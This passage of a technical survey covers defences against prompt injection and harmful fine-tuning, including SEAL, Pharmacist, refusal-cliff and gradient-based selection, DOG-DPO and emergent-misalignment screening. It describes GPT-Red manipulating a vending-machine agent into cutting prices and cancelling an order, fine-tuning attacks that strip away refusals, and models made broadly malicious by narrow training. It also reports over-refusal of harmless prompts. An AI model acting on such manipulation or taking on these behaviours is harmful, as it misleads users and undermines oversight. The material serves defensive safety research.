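GPT-Red trained less on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks than on other kinds of attack, so it may have produced weaker training data in those areas.

GPT-5.6 seems to have become robust without becoming less useful. The *GPT-Red* announcement reports no loss of normal abilities and, on tests designed to detect excessive refusal, no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. However, it gives no scores for the refusal tests, so readers can't tell how demanding they were.

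### Whether training can solve the problem

None of these companies claims that it can make an agent immune. Shi and colleagues report an academic consensus that training alone can't fully remove the vulnerability. They recommend combining training with other safeguards, since nobody can list every possible attack or measure protection against unknown ones. In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Seven months later, the *GPT-Red* paper still described robustness as "far from solved", although its researchers hope that stronger attackers will keep improving the defenders. GPT-6 Astra's results lend that hope some support.

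PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic used RL to reward Claude for identifying and refusing injections in simulated web pages. Such training is adaptive only if Anthropic updates the simulated attacks as it finds new weaknesses. Anthropic also scans untrusted content for injections with classifiers, which can protect an agent without changing its training data.

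When an automated attacker finds a weakness in another company's agent, the attacker's developer may not be able to retrain that agent. OpenAI's GPT-Red attacked an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and by July 2026 new safeguards were being tested.

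## Learning a weight for each example: SEAL and Pharmacist

Injection training depends on a supply of new attacks, but a developer may have only a fixed pool of examples and need to decide how much weight to give each one. The methods in this section learn these weights by optimisation, mainly using the model's loss on each example. Other methods use gradients or hidden states, and in Anthropic's A3, an AI agent sets the weights.

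### Weighting groups by their losses

The simplest version weights whole groups of examples. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do well overall while failing on a rare group. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;L_g(\theta)$$

Here L_g is the average loss on group g. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) developed a way to do this with large networks, working with image and text classifiers. One classifier, which judged hair colour in photographs, was 94.8% accurate overall but only 41.1% on its worst group.

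Their algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and multiplies it by the exponential of the step size η times the group's loss. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The model then takes a training step on the loss with these weights. Suppose a developer has three groups of safety data, starts with equal weights and sets η to 0.5:

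| | Plain harmful requests | Benign counterparts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Multiplier | 1.105 | 1.649 | 2.718 |
| Weight after one update | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Weight after two, if the losses stay the same | 11% | 24% | 65% |

The weights accumulate, so a group whose loss stays the highest gets a growing share of the training. Once its loss falls below the other groups' losses, its share shrinks again.

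Losses aren't always comparable between groups, however. A long, varied answer usually has a higher loss than a stock refusal, even if the model handles both kinds of request well. Group DRO also requires a group label for every training example, and a developer using someone else's data may not have those labels.

### Harmful examples in a customer's data

OpenAI, Mistral and other companies let customers fine-tune models on examples they upload. In harmful fine-tuning, some of these examples show the model complying with harmful requests, and training on them undoes its earlier training to refuse such requests.

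It doesn't take many harmful examples to weaken a model's safety training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples of a simple task, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.3% of harmful requests when the mixture contained no harmful examples, 33.7% when it contained 10%, and 61.7% when it contained 20%.

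The company controls the training but doesn't know which examples are harmful or how many there are. It usually has some safety data of its own that it trusts.

### How SEAL works

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, use such a trusted set to rank the customer's examples. They set this up as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. Each example i in a pool of N has an adjustable score ωᵢ, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

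$$w_i=\frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_j e^{\omega_j}}$$

The inner problem is to fine-tune the model on the weighted pool:

$$\theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{pool}}(\theta,\omega),\qquad L_{\text{pool}}(\theta,\omega)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The outer problem is to choose the scores so that the resulting model has a low average loss on the trusted set:

$$\min_\omega\;L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*(\omega))$$

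Solving this directly would mean repeating the whole fine-tuning run every time the scores changed, and Shen and colleagues' pool had about 112,000 of them. They therefore merge the two problems into one:

$$\min_{\theta,\omega}\;(1-\gamma)L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\gamma\Big[L_{\text{pool}}(\theta,\omega)-\min_{\theta'}L_{\text{pool}}(\theta',\omega)\Big]$$

The bracketed term measures how far the model is from the best possible fit to the weighted pool. It is zero when the model solves the inner problem, and γ sets how heavily any gap counts.

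Training can now adjust the model and the scores together. At each step, the main model learns from a trusted example and a weighted pool example, while a comparison model learns from the pool example alone. The score of that pool example then changes according to the difference between their losses:

$$\omega_i\leftarrow\omega_i-\alpha\,\big[\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\hat\theta)\big]\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial\omega_i}$$

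Here θ is the main model, θ̂ is the comparison model and α is a step size. The derivative is always positive, so the sign of the bracketed term determines whether the score rises or falls. Suppose a pool example gives instructions for a burglary, and its loss is 2.4 under the main model and 1.1 under the comparison model. Learning from the trusted data has made this response harder to predict, so its score falls. The score of an arithmetic answer with losses of 0.6 and 0.7 would rise slightly.

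Keeping two models loaded takes a lot of memory, so the experiments used a version without the comparison model. It assumes that a large enough model could fit every pool example almost perfectly, which makes the second loss in the bracket close to zero. The drawback is that an example can lose weight just for being hard to predict.

In the experiments, γ started at zero and rose by only 0.02 or 0.03 per epoch (one pass through the data) for two or three epochs. The main model therefore learned mostly from trusted data, and the ranking largely reflects how well such a model predicts each pool example.

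Finally, Shen and colleagues keep the top-ranked part of the pool, usually 80%, and fine-tune on it in the ordinary way. This reduces the finely graded weights to a choice between keeping and dropping each example.

The examples SEAL ranked lowest for Llama 3 include a sympathetic reply to someone who wants to train a dog to attack people, and SEAL was right to drop that reply. They also include a statement that the European University Association is headquartered in Brussels.

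### What SEAL achieved

The test pool combined 90,000 ordinary instructions from SlimOrca with 22,000 potentially unsafe examples from Anthropic's red-teaming data. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the whole pool. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, so 50 means no improvement. HH contains conversations that test both helpfulness and harmlessness, and HEx-PHI contains harmful requests.

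| Training data | Llama 3 8B, HH | Llama 3 8B, HEx-PHI | Merlinite 7B, HH | Merlinite 7B, HEx-PHI | Pythia 2.8B, HH | Pythia 2.8B, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 55.5 |
| 80% with wording most like the trusted set (DSIR) | 57.6 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 56.4 | 50.6 | 50.4 |
| Whole pool plus safety examples | 58.0 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 47.0 | 52.8 |
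| SEAL's 80% | 60.2 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 61.5 | 62.2 | 54.5 |
| SEAL's 80% plus safety examples | 67.2 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 64.9 | – | – |

SEAL did best on HH for all three models, but on HEx-PHI it clearly led only for Llama 3. On ordinary SlimOrca instructions, its answers were slightly better than the reference model's for the two larger models (win rates of 53.9% and 55.8%) and about equal for Pythia. The third row shows the method from Bianchi and colleagues, which adds safety examples that make up 2% or 3% of the data. This method is far simpler than SEAL and comes close to it in several columns. For Llama 3, combining the two worked much better than using either alone.

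These win rates don't measure how often a model gave harmful answers. A model can win a comparison with a slightly better refusal, or with a less harmful answer that is still harmful.

The set-up also suited SEAL in two ways. First, SEAL dropped 20% of the pool, which was about the share that was potentially unsafe, but a real company wouldn't know how much to drop. Second, the trusted set was another 112,000 instructions from SlimOrca, which also supplied the good part of the pool, so SEAL may have learned partly to recognise SlimOrca's style. Style can't be the whole explanation, since DSIR, which matches wording directly, usually did worse.

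An experiment with different cut-offs shows where careful ranking pays. The gains below are for Merlinite, relative to training on the whole pool, and a smaller model, Phi-3, did the ranking:

| Data kept | Safety gain | Gain on ordinary instructions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL's 80% | 19.1 points | 5.8 points | 33 hours |
| Random 80% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 13 hours |
| SEAL's 20% | 14.2 points | 3.3 points | 23 hours |
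| Random 20% | 15.2 points | 2.9 points | 3 hours |

Training on a random fifth of the data produced a model as safe as training on the fifth that SEAL selected, and took about an eighth of the time. Training on less data evidently prevents much of the damage by itself. SEAL is useful to a company that wants to keep most of the customer's examples.

If the pool is harmless, SEAL has little to remove. On one such pool, its average gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for random selection.

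### Pharmacist prepares for a later attack

SEAL needs to see the customer's data. Pharmacist works earlier, when the company is choosing its own safety data and doesn't know what customers will upload. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, look for the safety examples whose effect best survives later harmful fine-tuning. Their objective includes a simulated attack:

$$\min_\omega\;f\big(\theta^*(\omega)-\alpha\nabla h(\theta^*(\omega))\big)$$

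θ*(ω) is now the model after training on the weighted safety data, and h is its loss on harmful responses. Subtracting α∇h moves the model one step towards giving those responses. The function f is the loss on safe responses, measured after that step. The best weights are those that leave the model safe even after the simulated attack.

The harmful and safe responses answer the same 200 prompts. To keep the computation manageable, Liu, Mu and colleagues approximate θ*(ω) with a single training step from a partly trained model and treat a second-order term as a constant.

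The researchers used Pharmacist to pick 5,000 of 11,604 safety examples from BeaverTails and trained Llama 2 7B on them. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 mathematics examples, with up to 30% replaced by harmful ones. They repeated the experiment with 2,500 of the 5,018 examples in a second collection, RepNoise-Refusal. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers after the attack.

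| Safety data | BeaverTails | RepNoise-Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.1% | 25.9% |
| Random selection | 65.1% | 29.5% |
| Pharmacist's selection | 61.6% | 25.9% |

Pharmacist matched the full data set with about half the examples and beat random selection by three to four points. The choice of collection made ten times as much difference as using Pharmacist instead of random selection. A model whose safety training used BeaverTails gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of harmful requests even when the later fine-tuning data was clean, so the safety training had hardly worked. The DataRx experiments also suggest that BeaverTails needs strict filtering.

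It is also unclear whether the simulated attack helps. In the standard test, the model gave 61.3% unsafe answers with the attack's step size α at 0.1, 65.6% at 0.01, and 65.9% at 0.5. The last two results are worse than the 64.3% with no simulated attack. If the simulation worked as intended, the results should change more smoothly with α. Pharmacist's lead over random selection, which gave 65.1% in the same test, is about as large as these unexplained swings.

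### Bayesian Data Scheduler adjusts weights during fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues' method, Bayesian Data Scheduler, works while the company fine-tunes on the customer's data. It trains on trusted safety examples at full strength and on the customer's examples with learned weights. The Bayesian part treats each weight as an unknown quantity to infer from both data sets, and adds random noise to the updates so that they sample plausible values. Leaving out the noise and constants, the change in a score is:

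$$\Delta\omega_i\propto -\,w_i\big(\ell_i-\bar\ell\big),\qquad \bar\ell=\sum_k w_k\,\ell_k$$

An example's weight rises if its loss is below the weighted average and falls if its loss is above it. If three examples have equal weights and losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 3.0, the average is 1.4, so the first two weights rise and the third falls. Harmful examples tend to have high losses because the model is also learning to refuse similar requests in the trusted set.

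This is nearly the same update as in the version of SEAL that uses less compute. But here there is no cut-off to choose and no second training run, because this process produces the finished model.

In the sentence-judging task, the new method averaged 1.3% unsafe answers across mixtures with 0% to 20% harmful data. Booster, an earlier defence that simulates attacks in advance, averaged 10.9%, and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 33.6%. When 90% of the customer's data was harmful, the new method gave 1.5% unsafe answers, compared with 75.9% for Booster. Accuracy on the task stayed at about 93%.

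Most of this protection seems to come from mixing in trusted examples, and the weights remove most of the unsafe answers that remain. Without the trusted set, 77.9% of answers were unsafe even when only 10% of the customer's data was harmful, because nothing made the harmful examples harder to fit than the others. With the trusted set but no weights, 11.2% of answers were unsafe when 30% of the data was harmful. Adding the weights reduced this to 1.2%.

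The trusted set and the test requests both come from BeaverTails or an expanded version of it, so the very low figures are partly due to the similarity between them. Hu and colleagues also tried attack data from two quite different collections, and unsafe answers stayed below 2%, which is good evidence that the weighting works on unfamiliar harmful examples. They also describe an attack in which someone first teaches the model a code and then uploads harmful examples written in it, but they don't test their method against it.

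### Rewriting examples instead of weighting them

A developer can also change what the examples contain. *Data to Defense* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) rewrites 5% of the ordinary fine-tuning texts to carry a safety message. GPT-4o adds phrases about ethics and caution to answers to everyday questions, producing several versions of each. The method keeps the versions that remain helpful and have the highest perplexity under the target model, then rewrites those again.

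Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so this method favours the high-loss examples that SEAL would tend to drop. Both choices make sense, because a high loss in an untrusted pool may mean that an example conflicts with safe behaviour, whereas a high loss on text that GPT-4o has just made safer suggests that the model can still learn from it.

With 10% harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, Llama 3 8B answered 15.2% of harmful requests safely. Mixing in the rewritten texts raised this to 83.6%, about the same as mixing in ordinary safety examples (82.7%). For Mistral 7B, ordinary safety examples did better, at 84.5% compared with 72.2% for the rewritten texts. The paper's best result for Llama 3 8B under this attack, 99.2%, came from training on rewritten texts before, during and after the harmful fine-tuning.

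For Llama 3, rewriting preserved general helpfulness slightly better than safety examples did (3.80 out of 5 against 3.62). But the helpfulness test didn't specifically target over-refusal, and Kim and Kim's experiments suggest that repeated stock phrases can cause it.

### Do the weights wash out?

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that weighting has a lasting effect. If a model can fit every training example perfectly, any perfect fit makes the weighted sum of the losses zero, whatever the positive weights are. Changing the weights then does not make one perfect fit better than another.

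Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed this in practice. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the classifiers early in training, but after enough epochs most weighted classifiers behaved like unweighted ones. The same happened when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. Penalising large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, another common way to limit overfitting, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal explanation that also covers learned weights.

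Sagawa and colleagues ran into the same problem with group DRO. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, first with ordinary training and then with group DRO.

| Task | Trained until the model fits the data | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 60.0% / 76.9% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% / 41.1% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.7% / 66.4% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

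DRO made almost no difference on two of the three tasks until the researchers stopped training early. A strong penalty on large parameters also helped with the images but not with the language task.

Language-model fine-tuning usually lasts only a few epochs (two or three in SEAL's runs), so it often stops early by default. This probably avoids much of the problem, although the experiments by Byrd and Lipton and by Sagawa and colleagues used classifiers, not models that write responses.

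SEAL and Pharmacist have a second protection. Their final training runs leave out the low-ranked examples, so the model can't gradually fit them. Byrd and Lipton draw a similar contrast between down-weighting examples and removing them.

Bayesian Data Scheduler is a better test because it keeps every example and trains for 20 epochs. Unsafe answers fell from 11.2% to 1.2%, so its weights still mattered at the end. One likely reason is that the harmful examples contradict the trusted ones, so the model can't easily fit both. Another is that over a run of this length, a weight very close to zero has nearly the same effect as removing the example. This evidence comes from one model and one simple task, and much longer training could weaken the effect.

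The version of SEAL that needs less compute assumes that a model could fit the whole pool almost perfectly, and Bayesian Data Scheduler makes a similar assumption. But if fine-tuning actually reached such a fit, the choice of positive weights would hardly matter. The shortcut works in practice because training stops well before that point or because the trusted data moves the model away from it.

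### Cost and the trusted set

Ranking the pool with SEAL took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours for ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. The company can reuse the ranking only for the same pool, which helps little if every customer uploads different data. Pharmacist's selection took 3.9 hours, and training on the smaller set saved 1.7 hours per model, so the method saves time overall from the third model onward. Bayesian Data Scheduler adds by far the least time, lengthening each epoch by less than 2%.

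All three methods depend on examples that the developer already trusts. The trusted set can be small, since Bayesian Data Scheduler kept unsafe answers to 1.7% with only 100 examples. Its content matters more than its size. If it consists only of refusals, a method may treat a pharmacist's ordinary questions about overdoses like a poisoner's and reduce the weight of both.

Hu and colleagues' results raise some concern about refusals of harmless requests, because their fine-tuned model refused 21.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts outright, including one about how to poison a character in a video game. They attribute these refusals to the original model's poor understanding of language, but they don't report how often it refused the same prompts before fine-tuning.

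Examples that agree with the trusted set will get higher weights, whether or not they relate to safety. Hu and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to amplify a particular ideology in a model.

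## Choosing examples by what happens inside the model

A model's loss on an example measures how improbable the response is under the model, but doesn't explain why. Some methods therefore use the model's hidden states or its gradients. An example's gradient gives the direction and size of the change that training on it would make to the parameters. These measurements can distinguish failures that produce the same output. For example, a model that explains how to make a weapon may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected the danger and answered anyway.

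### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that many reasoning models register the danger and answer anyway. They used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads hidden states. For each token j, the probe computes a refusal score between 0 and 1:

$$s_j=\sigma(w^\top h_j+b)$$

Here h_j is the hidden state at that token in the model's last layer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b so that the score is high when the model is about to refuse. The 256 training examples were refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, with hidden states taken from the last token before the answer. The probe classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly.

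Yin and colleagues then computed the score at every token of the model's reasoning about harmful requests. In models with poor safety records, the score climbed and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which are the fixed text that closes the reasoning. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff.

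The collapse seems to partly cause the unsafe answers. Yin and colleagues traced it to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling a few of these heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. The researchers don't recommend this as a remedy, because the same heads may be useful for other tasks.

The probe may partly detect harmful subject matter, because its training data paired refusals only with harmful requests and ordinary answers only with harmless ones. The high score during the reasoning therefore may not mean that the model intends to refuse.

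Other researchers place the decision much earlier. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that in distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning can determine whether the model refuses. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), words like "Okay" crowd out refusal openings at the first token, even when the model eventually refuses. The drop at the end may therefore be a late sign of an earlier failure, though it could still be a good guide to which examples the model needs.

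### Selecting the largest drops

Yin and colleagues score each training prompt by the size of the drop:

$$\text{MS}=I-I'$$

I is the refusal score on the plateau, and I′ is the score just before the answer. The method keeps the prompts with the largest differences between the two scores and fine-tunes the model on those examples.

This differs from choosing the prompts on which the model fails. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to two prompts, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 on the first and from 0.3 to 0.1 on the second. The method favours the first prompt because its drop is 0.7, compared with 0.2 for the second. It therefore favours prompts that the model detected as harmful but answered anyway, and it may not select jailbreaks disguised well enough that the model never detected the harm.

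The researchers selected 700 of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples and fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on them. Each cell below gives the result for the 8-billion-parameter model, then the 7-billion-parameter one. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
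| Everything | 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| Unsafe cases found by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% | 40.8% / 43.4% |
| Unsafe cases found by a judge model | 5,616 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

Training on the 700 examples removed most of the failures and lowered MMLU-Pro scores the least. Yin and colleagues call the safety results comparable to those of full training, but this slightly overstates them. The attack success rate was two to five points higher than with full training in every comparison, and it was six times as high for the smaller model on WildJailbreak.

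The comparison also lacks a random sample of 700 examples. In the STAR-1 experiments, a random 1,000 examples from SafeChain worked almost as well as all 40,000. Redundancy in WildJailbreak, rather than careful selection, may therefore explain much of the reduction in data here. Training on so few examples would also damage other abilities less, however the developer chose the examples.

Over-refusal is also an open question, because the researchers didn't test for it. The selection rule gives some reason for concern, since it would rarely select benign counterparts. A harmless prompt should have a low refusal score throughout the reasoning, which leaves little room for a drop.

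### Dropping the largest gradients

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, start with a safe model and try to keep it safe while it learns harmless new tasks. They measure the length of each example's gradient before training:

$$G_i=\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i(\theta_0)\rVert_2$$

θ₀ stands for the original parameters. A large G means that the example would push the model hard, but it doesn't say in which direction.

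In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. They varied only how the examples were chosen. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Examples selected | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
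| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Bach and colleagues then had the models learn four tasks in sequence, including mathematics and medical questions. Their method discards examples with unusually high or low losses from each batch, computes gradients for the rest and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. Averaged over the four stages, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5 was 10.2%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 31.1% for random selection. For Llama, the figures were 18.3%, 44.2% and 31.9%. The rates varied a lot between stages. Performance on the new tasks was similar to or better than with ordinary fine-tuning. The method increases computation by 51%.

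Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, with attack success rates of 8.4% for Qwen2.5 and 13.3% for Llama. It lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points across the three models tested, presumably because examples that barely change a model also teach it little.

The examples with large gradients are mundane, and many ask the model to classify something or give a short factual answer. Their responses average 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group and 201.7 for the group with the smallest gradients. A chat model tends to answer in full sentences, so a one-word training response is improbable and produces a large gradient. A simpler rule that dropped very short answers might achieve some of the same benefit.

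Bach and colleagues suspect that these examples push the model back towards its state before safety training. After training on them, the model's output probabilities were closer to those of the base model. But the examples' gradients pointed only slightly more in that direction than the middle group's, so the explanation remains tentative. The size of the updates doesn't fully explain the problem either, because gradient clipping, which shortens large gradients but keeps the examples, lowered Qwen2.5's attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%.

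### Repairing a model and leaving it alone

Yin and colleagues look for examples that expose the model's largest weakness, while Bach and colleagues avoid those that would move the model most. The two rules could easily lead to opposite choices about the same example. If a model is about to comply with a harmful request and the training response is a refusal, that refusal is improbable under the model and its gradient is probably large. Bach and colleagues' filter would therefore tend to drop an example that Yin and colleagues would want to keep.

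The difference is probably due to their purposes. Yin and colleagues are repairing an unsafe model with safety data, so a large change is usually an improvement. Bach and colleagues are teaching a safe model something unrelated to safety, so a large change brings no safety benefit and may undo earlier training. The DataRx experiments fit this explanation, since prompts the model had failed to refuse made better safety data than prompts it already refused.

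A developer could therefore apply the two rules to different parts of the same data mixture, choosing safety examples by the refusal drop and filtering the ordinary task data by gradient. Neither paper tests this combination or checks whether the examples with the largest drops have large gradients.

### Choosing a varied set of preferences

Both rules score each example separately, so they can select hundreds of examples that teach the same thing. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, address this for preference data, in which each prompt x has a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. They represent each pair by the difference between the model's average hidden states for the two responses:

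$$z_i=h(x_i,y_i^+)-h(x_i,y_i^-)$$

This vector approximates the direction in which training on the pair would change the model. Two pairs in which the preferred response refuses to give bomb-making instructions probably have similar vectors, so training on the second as well adds little.

The researchers combined five preference data sets. They measured each vector along the main directions of variation in the largest set, and along any further directions specific to the pair's own set. These measurements give every pair a strength q and every two pairs a similarity K between 0 and 1. The method then looks for the subset S with the largest value of:

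$$\log\det(L_S),\qquad L_{ij}=q_i\,q_j\,K_{ij}$$

The determinant acts like a volume, which grows when the vectors are strong and shrinks when they are alike. For two pairs, it equals:

$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-K^2)$$

Two strong but nearly identical pairs, with strengths of 3 and a similarity of 0.99 to each other, score about 1.6. Two weaker but very different pairs, with strengths of 2 and a similarity of 0.1, score about 15.8, so the method would choose them. In practice, it builds the set one pair at a time and adds a small bonus for strength.

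The table shows the average attack success rate over four tests after DPO.

| Preference pairs | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 38.5% |
| Random 30,000 | 18.9% | 30.8% |
| 30,000 chosen with a reward model | 4.0% | 28.4% |
| 30,000 chosen by DOG-DPO | 3.4% | 22.8% |
| All 259,000 | 2.3% | 25.6% |

With 11.6% of the pairs, DOG-DPO came close to full training for Llama and did better than full training for Gemma. It also clearly beat a random sample of the same size, a comparison that Yin and colleagues' experiment did not include. Selection took less than 24 minutes. Llama still averaged higher with the full data on two other tests, which cover truthfulness and toxic language (60.3% against 57.6%).

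Variety mattered most when the set was small. With 10,000 pairs, ranking by strength and ignoring similarity gave Llama an attack success rate of 9.2%, compared with 4.4% for the full method. With 30,000 pairs, the gap was less than half a percentage point for both models. This ranking balanced two measures of strength. Using only one measure raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 10.5% to 25.5%, even with 30,000 pairs.

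A rival to DOG-DPO uses a trial DPO run to filter out unstable examples. A larger Llama model trained this way resisted every attack in three tests but refused 39% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Zhang, Nian and colleagues report no such problem with DOG-DPO.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow area can also change a model's behaviour much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code and found that it gave malicious responses to prompts unrelated to code. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found the effect in other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families,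 sizes and fine-tuning methods.

The cause is still disputed. One explanation is that the model already contains something like a malicious character, which fine-tuning strengthens. Another is that the data implies a bad intention, which the model then applies elsewhere. A third, from Soligo and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, is that training favours general misbehaviour because it fits the data with a lower loss and is more stable. They found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow area it was trained on if training also penalises changes to its other outputs.

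The subject of a training example is therefore a poor guide to its effects. A developer who checks only whether a coding data set makes a model worse at coding could miss the main damage.

### Scoring data with persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, offer a way to look for such damage before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users regardless of the truth). *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes the usual way to compute a direction of this kind. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, average its hidden states in each condition, and take the difference:

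$$v=\frac{\bar a_{+}-\bar a_{-}}{\lVert\bar a_{+}-\bar a_{-}\rVert}$$

To score a training example with request x and response y, they compare y with the response y′ that the model would have written by itself:

$$\text{score}=v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

Here, *a* is the model's hidden state for the request and response. A high score predicts that the example will push the model towards the trait.

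Suppose the trait is "evil", and a training response full of threats measures 4.0 along the vector. If the request was for advice about a neighbour and the model's own response measures 0.5, the example's score is the difference, 3.5. If the request was for a villain's speech and the model's own response measures 3.8, the score is 0.2, because the model already writes villains that way. A faster method, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own response, so it would treat the two examples alike.

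In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested both scores on four data sets in which half the examples were bad: strange opinions, harmful medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They removed the examples with the highest scores, fine-tuned a model on the rest and had a judge rate how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100.

A small share of the training examples can cause most of the harm. Removing high-scoring examples substantially reduced the evil rating, and training only on the 10% to 20% with the highest scores could make a model more evil than training on the whole set. For insecure code, the rating was about 1 after training on the full data and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected part.

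The persona scores worked well when the bad data was close to the trait, as with medical advice and opinions. They were less reliable for mistakes in mathematics, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, even if training on many of them affects the model's character. Kowal and colleagues got better results with a method that uses gradients to estimate how training on each example would change the trait. This method took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the persona score and 57 for the vector filter.

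They also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation test from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same conversation score and an evil rating of 0.8. The filter kept the benefit of the data and avoided most of the harm, though the harm was small even without filtering.

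### The limits of screening examples one at a time

Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Even a perfect screen for bad examples might not prevent this, because the harm may not lie in any single example.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives direct evidence of this from distillation. A student model wrote responses, and a misaligned teacher model guided how it should change them. In one version, a judge removed misaligned or incoherent responses, 15% to 20% of the total, before training. The filter barely changed the rate of misaligned answers, which was 39.6% with it and 39.3% without it for Llama, 37.6% and 36.8% for Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% for OLMo. The teacher's influence evidently came through in responses that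 passed the filter.

An alternative is to predict the effect of the whole data set. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) summarises a data set as an average hidden state, adds this to the model's hidden states while it answers test questions, before any training on the data, and checks whether its behaviour changes. The model's state before training may also help predict the effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's hidden states on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

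Companies that fine-tune someone else's model usually can't read its hidden states. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, instead have a language model read the data and rate how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines those ratings with how common the failure is and how often the target model already shows it. Given one case in which fine-tuning caused a failure and one in which it didn't, this method rated the harmful case riskier about 80% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and leading language models predicting directly scored between 48% and 65%.

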